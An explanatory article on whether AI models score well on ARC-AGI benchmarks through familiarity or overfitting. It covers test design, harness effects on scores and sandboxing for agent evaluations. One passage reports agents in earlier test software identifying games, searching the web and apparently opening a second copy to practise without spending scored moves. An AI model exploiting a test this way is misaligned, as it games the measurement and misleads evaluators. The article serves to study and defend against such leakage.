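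The ARC Prize team believes that commercial models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in this way. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether this was accidental or deliberate, and they don't name a company that ran such a cycle.

A better documented case involves far fewer tasks. When Chollet reported o3's high score on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, he noted that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks. OpenAI described these as a tiny fraction of o3's training data, and Chollet saw no sign that OpenAI had added synthetic ARC tasks. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 trained without the ARC tasks, so he could not say how much that training had helped.

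### The colour names in Gemini 3's reasoning

ARC Prize's published evidence that models are familiar with the test comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC's task files store each cell as a digit, and by convention each digit has a fixed colour. ARC Prize gave the model only the digits, in a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Gemini's reasoning nevertheless included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

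These are the right colours for ARC, and nothing about the digits suggests them. Randomly assigning ten colours to ten digits would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. The standard numbering of colours in computer terminals would have made 3 yellow and 6 cyan. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data are well represented in the model, and that the arrangement of the digits was enough for it to connect them with ARC.

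This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material and that the model recognised the format. It is much weaker evidence that the model was trained on many ARC tasks, because it could have learned the colour code from papers, software or online discussions. It also does not show that Gemini recalled a rule, since a solver who knows that ARC displays 3 as green still has to work out whether to move the green cells, count them or delete them.

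The quotation doesn't show the size of any effect on the score either. The team published one example and no count of how often the colour names appeared. The source *ARC-AGI-3* cites for it is a collection of Gemini's runs on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2, and the model could have seen those tasks in training. Chollet and colleagues think that familiarity helps models solve ARC tasks, but say they cannot precisely quantify how much.

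### Is familiarity ordinary preparation?

One reply is that knowing the format of a test is ordinary preparation. ARC Prize published the training tasks for that purpose, and Chollet wrote that training o3 on them was "what the public training set is for". A student who practises on past papers still has to solve new questions in the exam. The colour names might make the comparison with people fairer, since human volunteers see coloured grids and the model receives only digits.

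This is convincing for a few hundred tasks, but less so as practice begins to cover the rules as well as the format. In the example above, a model given 1,000 practice tasks would still have to work out nearly every hidden rule, while a model given three million would already have seen most of them. No set number of tasks separates learning the format from learning the answers to the kind of question on the test.

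The objection also depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. Practice matters a great deal if they want to predict how a model will do in a field nobody has prepared it for, which is what ARC Prize intends the benchmark to indicate, but not if they only want to know whether the model can solve ARC puzzles.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper goes further and argues that current models' reasoning is tied to their knowledge of a field, whereas human reasoning is not. The colour names can't support such a broad contrast, and people also reason better about things they know. Testing the claim requires measuring how much worse people and models each reason when the material is unfamiliar.

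### Controls that could measure the effect

A developer could measure the effect most directly by training two copies of a model, one with ARC-like data and one without. This is expensive for a large model. Outsiders can't do it, but they can change the test instead.

**Recoded symbols.** GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with other symbols. Running the same replacement on a new kind of grid puzzle would help show how much of that loss came from losing a familiar code:

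```
effect of ARC's code  ≈  (ARC with digits − ARC with symbols)
                         − (new puzzle with digits − new puzzle with symbols)
```

If the symbols lowered scores by 14 points on ARC and 10 on the new puzzle, familiarity with ARC's code would account for about four points of the drop on ARC. This estimate would exclude any benefit from knowing ARC's usual grid sizes and rules, which recoding doesn't change.

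**Unfamiliar formats.** A researcher could apply the majority-colour rule to beads on branching strings instead of square grids. If people found both versions equally easy but a model did much worse on the beads, its skill would seem to depend on ARC's format. The researcher would have to check that the model could read the new format accurately, because misreading the beads would lower the score in the same way.

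A model can't have trained on a task written after its training ended, but it may have trained on many like it. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in the video game *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel, so knowledge of the original could have helped. Researchers would learn more by writing two sets of new tasks that are equally hard for humans, one in ARC's style and one in an unfamiliar style. If a model did much better on the ARC-style tasks, familiarity would probably explain some of its ARC score.

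### How ARC-AGI-3 separates its public and hidden games

For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Each game has several levels, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player acts by pressing up to five keys, undoing a move or selecting a cell. The designers avoided letters, numbers, cultural conventions such as green for "go", and similarities to existing video games. They identify each game by a four-character code because a descriptive name might reveal its goal.

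The designers also tested whether the games differed from one another. If one program could play two games and was at most half the combined length of separate programs for each, the games probably had too much in common.

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public demonstration | 25 | Showing people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models |
| Fully private | 55 | The yearly competition |

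ARC-AGI-2 has roughly ten public tasks for each private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for each public one. The public games are easier than the hidden ones and share few mechanics with them. A developer could still generate a million imitations of the public games, but in terms of the coverage formula, most of them would come from a different pool from the hidden games.

Comparing scores on public and hidden games is a common way to check whether a model has learned the public ones, but it is less useful here because the hidden games are meant to be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set with the same software, and the difference in difficulty could explain the whole gap.

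One of the two kinds of overfitting that ARC Prize distinguishes is *task-specific* overfitting, which means preparing for particular public games. To show how easy this is, the organisers released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human moves. They therefore never report public-set scores on the official leaderboard.

*Domain-specific* overfitting means preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training on many artificial lookalikes. Making the hidden games different reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it, because they still use the same grid, actions and scoring. ARC Prize tries to discount such preparation by testing general-purpose models with a short prompt that tells them only that they are playing a game, that they should win and how to reply. But it can't inspect what companies trained those models on.

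The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each completed level:

```
level score = (human baseline actions / player's actions)²
```

A player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one who takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the extra credit for beating the baseline is capped. The baseline comes from people playing the game for the first time, so it includes their exploratory moves. A model that already knew the game could skip this exploration and appear to be an exceptionally efficient learner, so the scoring rewards prior knowledge unless the games are new.

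A score of 100% is well above average human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public set.

### Mistaking a new game for an old one

Familiarity can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of those two models playing public games. AI coding tools compared each model's reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

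The models repeatedly explained new games by analogy with old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and Breakout. In ls20, which requires the player to combine keys, GPT-5.5 treated the game as Breakout and scored zero. In cd82, the player must turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern, but the model tried ideas from games about sand and flood-filling. ARC Prize concluded that the models often built a complete theory of a game from a visual resemblance, then wasted moves testing it.

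These mistakes show that the models used what they knew about other games, but they also suggest that the models didn't know these games in detail. GPT-5.5 didn't recognise ls20, although outside researchers had been working with it since before the full benchmark came out, so a game can be public for months without a model being able to recall how to play it.

A model could complete a level without working out the rules of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push objects, but it kept to the same assumption and clicked on one target after another. A later level can therefore expose a shortcut that worked on an earlier one, just as an extra test input can in an ordinary ARC task.

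ARC Prize doesn't report how often each kind of mistake occurred. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard tests, so the team asked it to describe its thinking in separate runs. Those instructions may have encouraged more comparisons with known games. Both models scored below 0.5% on the semi-private set, and more successful models may not make the same mistakes.

### Hiding the name of the benchmark

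Gemini recognised ARC although nobody had mentioned it. An agent that can run programs and search its computer has more ways to find out which test it is taking, and might then look up the solution. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) tried to prevent this while OpenAI models played the 25 public games.

The precautions followed problems in Rodionov's earlier work. His first versions of the test software had exposed enough information for an agent to identify a game, search the web for it or open a second copy in which to practise without using up scored moves. He found a clear case of unintended access to information and an apparent case of a second copy. He had already tightened the software in response, and the new study used these precautions:

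- He ran each agent in an isolated container and removed every reference to ARC from the files and programs it could see.
- He removed the games' true identifiers from files, running processes, system settings and server replies.
- He blocked web search and general internet access, leaving only the connections needed to run the model.
- He made the server reject any attempt to open a second copy of the game.
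- He started every game with an empty workspace, so that an agent could not carry notes from one game to another.

The study compared four sets of instructions. The simplest was for the agent to keep a written description of how the game worked. The most demanding was for it to also write a program that simulated the game, simplify the program repeatedly, and check that it reproduced every move recorded so far. All the agents could write and run code.

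At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels and scored 96.0% with the written description and 98.8% with the checked simulation. It used 10,111 and 7,758 actions respectively, compared with a human baseline of 17,135.

Rodionov limits the claim to the public games because they were released before GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding a game's name removes an obvious cue, but the model could still recognise the game from how it looks or responds to moves. He also ran each game only once under each condition, so the results can't show how much performance varies between attempts. He calls for tests on sealed or newly generated games.

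Running the same agents with the names visible would have shown whether hiding them mattered. To test for visual recognition, a researcher could change the colours of the public games, or rotate them, while keeping the rules the same. If the agents then needed many more moves to get started, they had probably relied partly on memory.

GPT-5.4, an older model, is unlikely to have trained on most of the public games, because ARC Prize had already tested it when the full benchmark came out in March. In Rodionov's study, it scored between 31% and 54%, depending on its instructions and reasoning setting. This is some evidence that a model can do fairly well on these games without having trained on them, given suitable software. But the person who designs that software may know the games, even if their names are hidden from the model.

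Zeng, Wang and colleagues report a similar result in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their system, Schema, also has a model write a program for each game and test it against past moves. It reached 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they replayed every game that had scored below 80%, using a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, which raises the average. Rodionov avoided a related bias by discarding all 25 games and starting again if a technical failure ruined one.

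### From below 1% to 100%

A *harness* is the software that passes information between a game and a model. It determines what the model can remember, whether it can run code, and what advice it receives. The harness matters more in ARC-AGI-3 than in the earlier benchmarks because a player has to learn over hundreds of moves.

ARC Prize originally decided not to allow special harnesses on its official leaderboard. Before launch, researchers had built harnesses using three public games, and the organisers then tested these harnesses on public games the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The organisers concluded that such software could help on some games without making a model better at new ones in general.

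OpenAI then showed that the official software itself had a large effect on the score. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, keeping only a record of moves and short notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with *compaction*, which summarises older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one sixth as much text.

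Retained reasoning and compaction help a model use what it has already learned about a game. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but these settings contain no information about the games, and its customers can use them for any purpose. A harness containing strategies for ARC-AGI-3 would supply part of the solution. According to The Decoder, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that the settings and cost were clearly reported.

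ARC Prize now reports some models' results under two setups. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. A *provider adapter* uses the model company's own system to preserve the model's reasoning and compact long conversations.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | Not reported |
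| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores up to July come from ARC Prize's tests, though The Decoder is the source for Opus 5. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Faisal reports the December figures. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had already described GPT-6.2 Astra in November as the first model to reach 100%.

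Scores in the standard-harness column rose from below 1% to 81.2% in about nine months, so better software can't explain all the progress. But people have exaggerated the rise by comparing scores from different columns. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%, and some news reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage did so. The like-for-like increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

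For GPT-6 Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW, it scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. On combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times faster. Retained private reasoning can't easily explain the result at "none", since there should have been little or none to retain. Better access to earlier moves may explain more of it, but finding out would require testing retained reasoning and compaction separately.

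The run with the adapter, which scored 99.9%, also cost less. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on it and $26,098 on the best standard run. The standard run cost more because the model took more moves without a good record of what it had learned.

Both columns measure the model together with its memory setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% measures how well it plays when it has to choose which notes to keep, and its 100% measures how well it plays with the memory system OpenAI built for it. The adapter brings no knowledge of the games, so the model still worked out their rules itself. But the extra 30 points should not be attributed to the model alone, and its standard score should not be treated as the limit of what it can learn.

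Rankings depend on the harness too. On the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 20 points on that harness, but by less than three with adapters. Researchers comparing models should use the same harness for all of them, though it may suit some better than others. Someone choosing a product would learn more from the results and cost of each company's best general-purpose setup.

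### How much familiarity could explain the hidden scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private set, which is much better evidence of learning than Rodionov's result on public games. The model could not have learned the rules of the 55 hidden games from the 25 public ones, because their mechanics are largely different. It also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

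ARC Prize says that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions and invented its own shorthand to track them. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces an example from the game s5i5, in which the model recorded the level, the direction of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, then noted which controls changed them. Such notes are evidence that a model represents a game's rules instead of replaying a list of moves. However, s5i5 is a public game that came out several months before Astra. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of this kind, says the key open question is how robust the ability is.

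Astra could still have had two kinds of preparation for the hidden games. OpenAI could have trained it on large numbers of invented games with the same controls and grid, and ARC Prize had been sending semi-private games to model providers since at least March. There is no direct evidence that either affected the score. The standard-harness result makes it hard to argue that Astra had simply memorised solutions, because a model that could recall the right moves would have needed a long memory much less.

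The competition avoids sending its games to model providers, but it allows preparation for this kind of game. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. In June, the team had led with The Duck, which ARC Prize describes as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python code. The organisers say the hidden games "can't be memorized", which is reasonable for the individual games, but a team can still spend months designing a system for games of this type. Because the winning systems are open source, researchers could run them unchanged on games with a different display and different controls, and measure how much of their skill remains.
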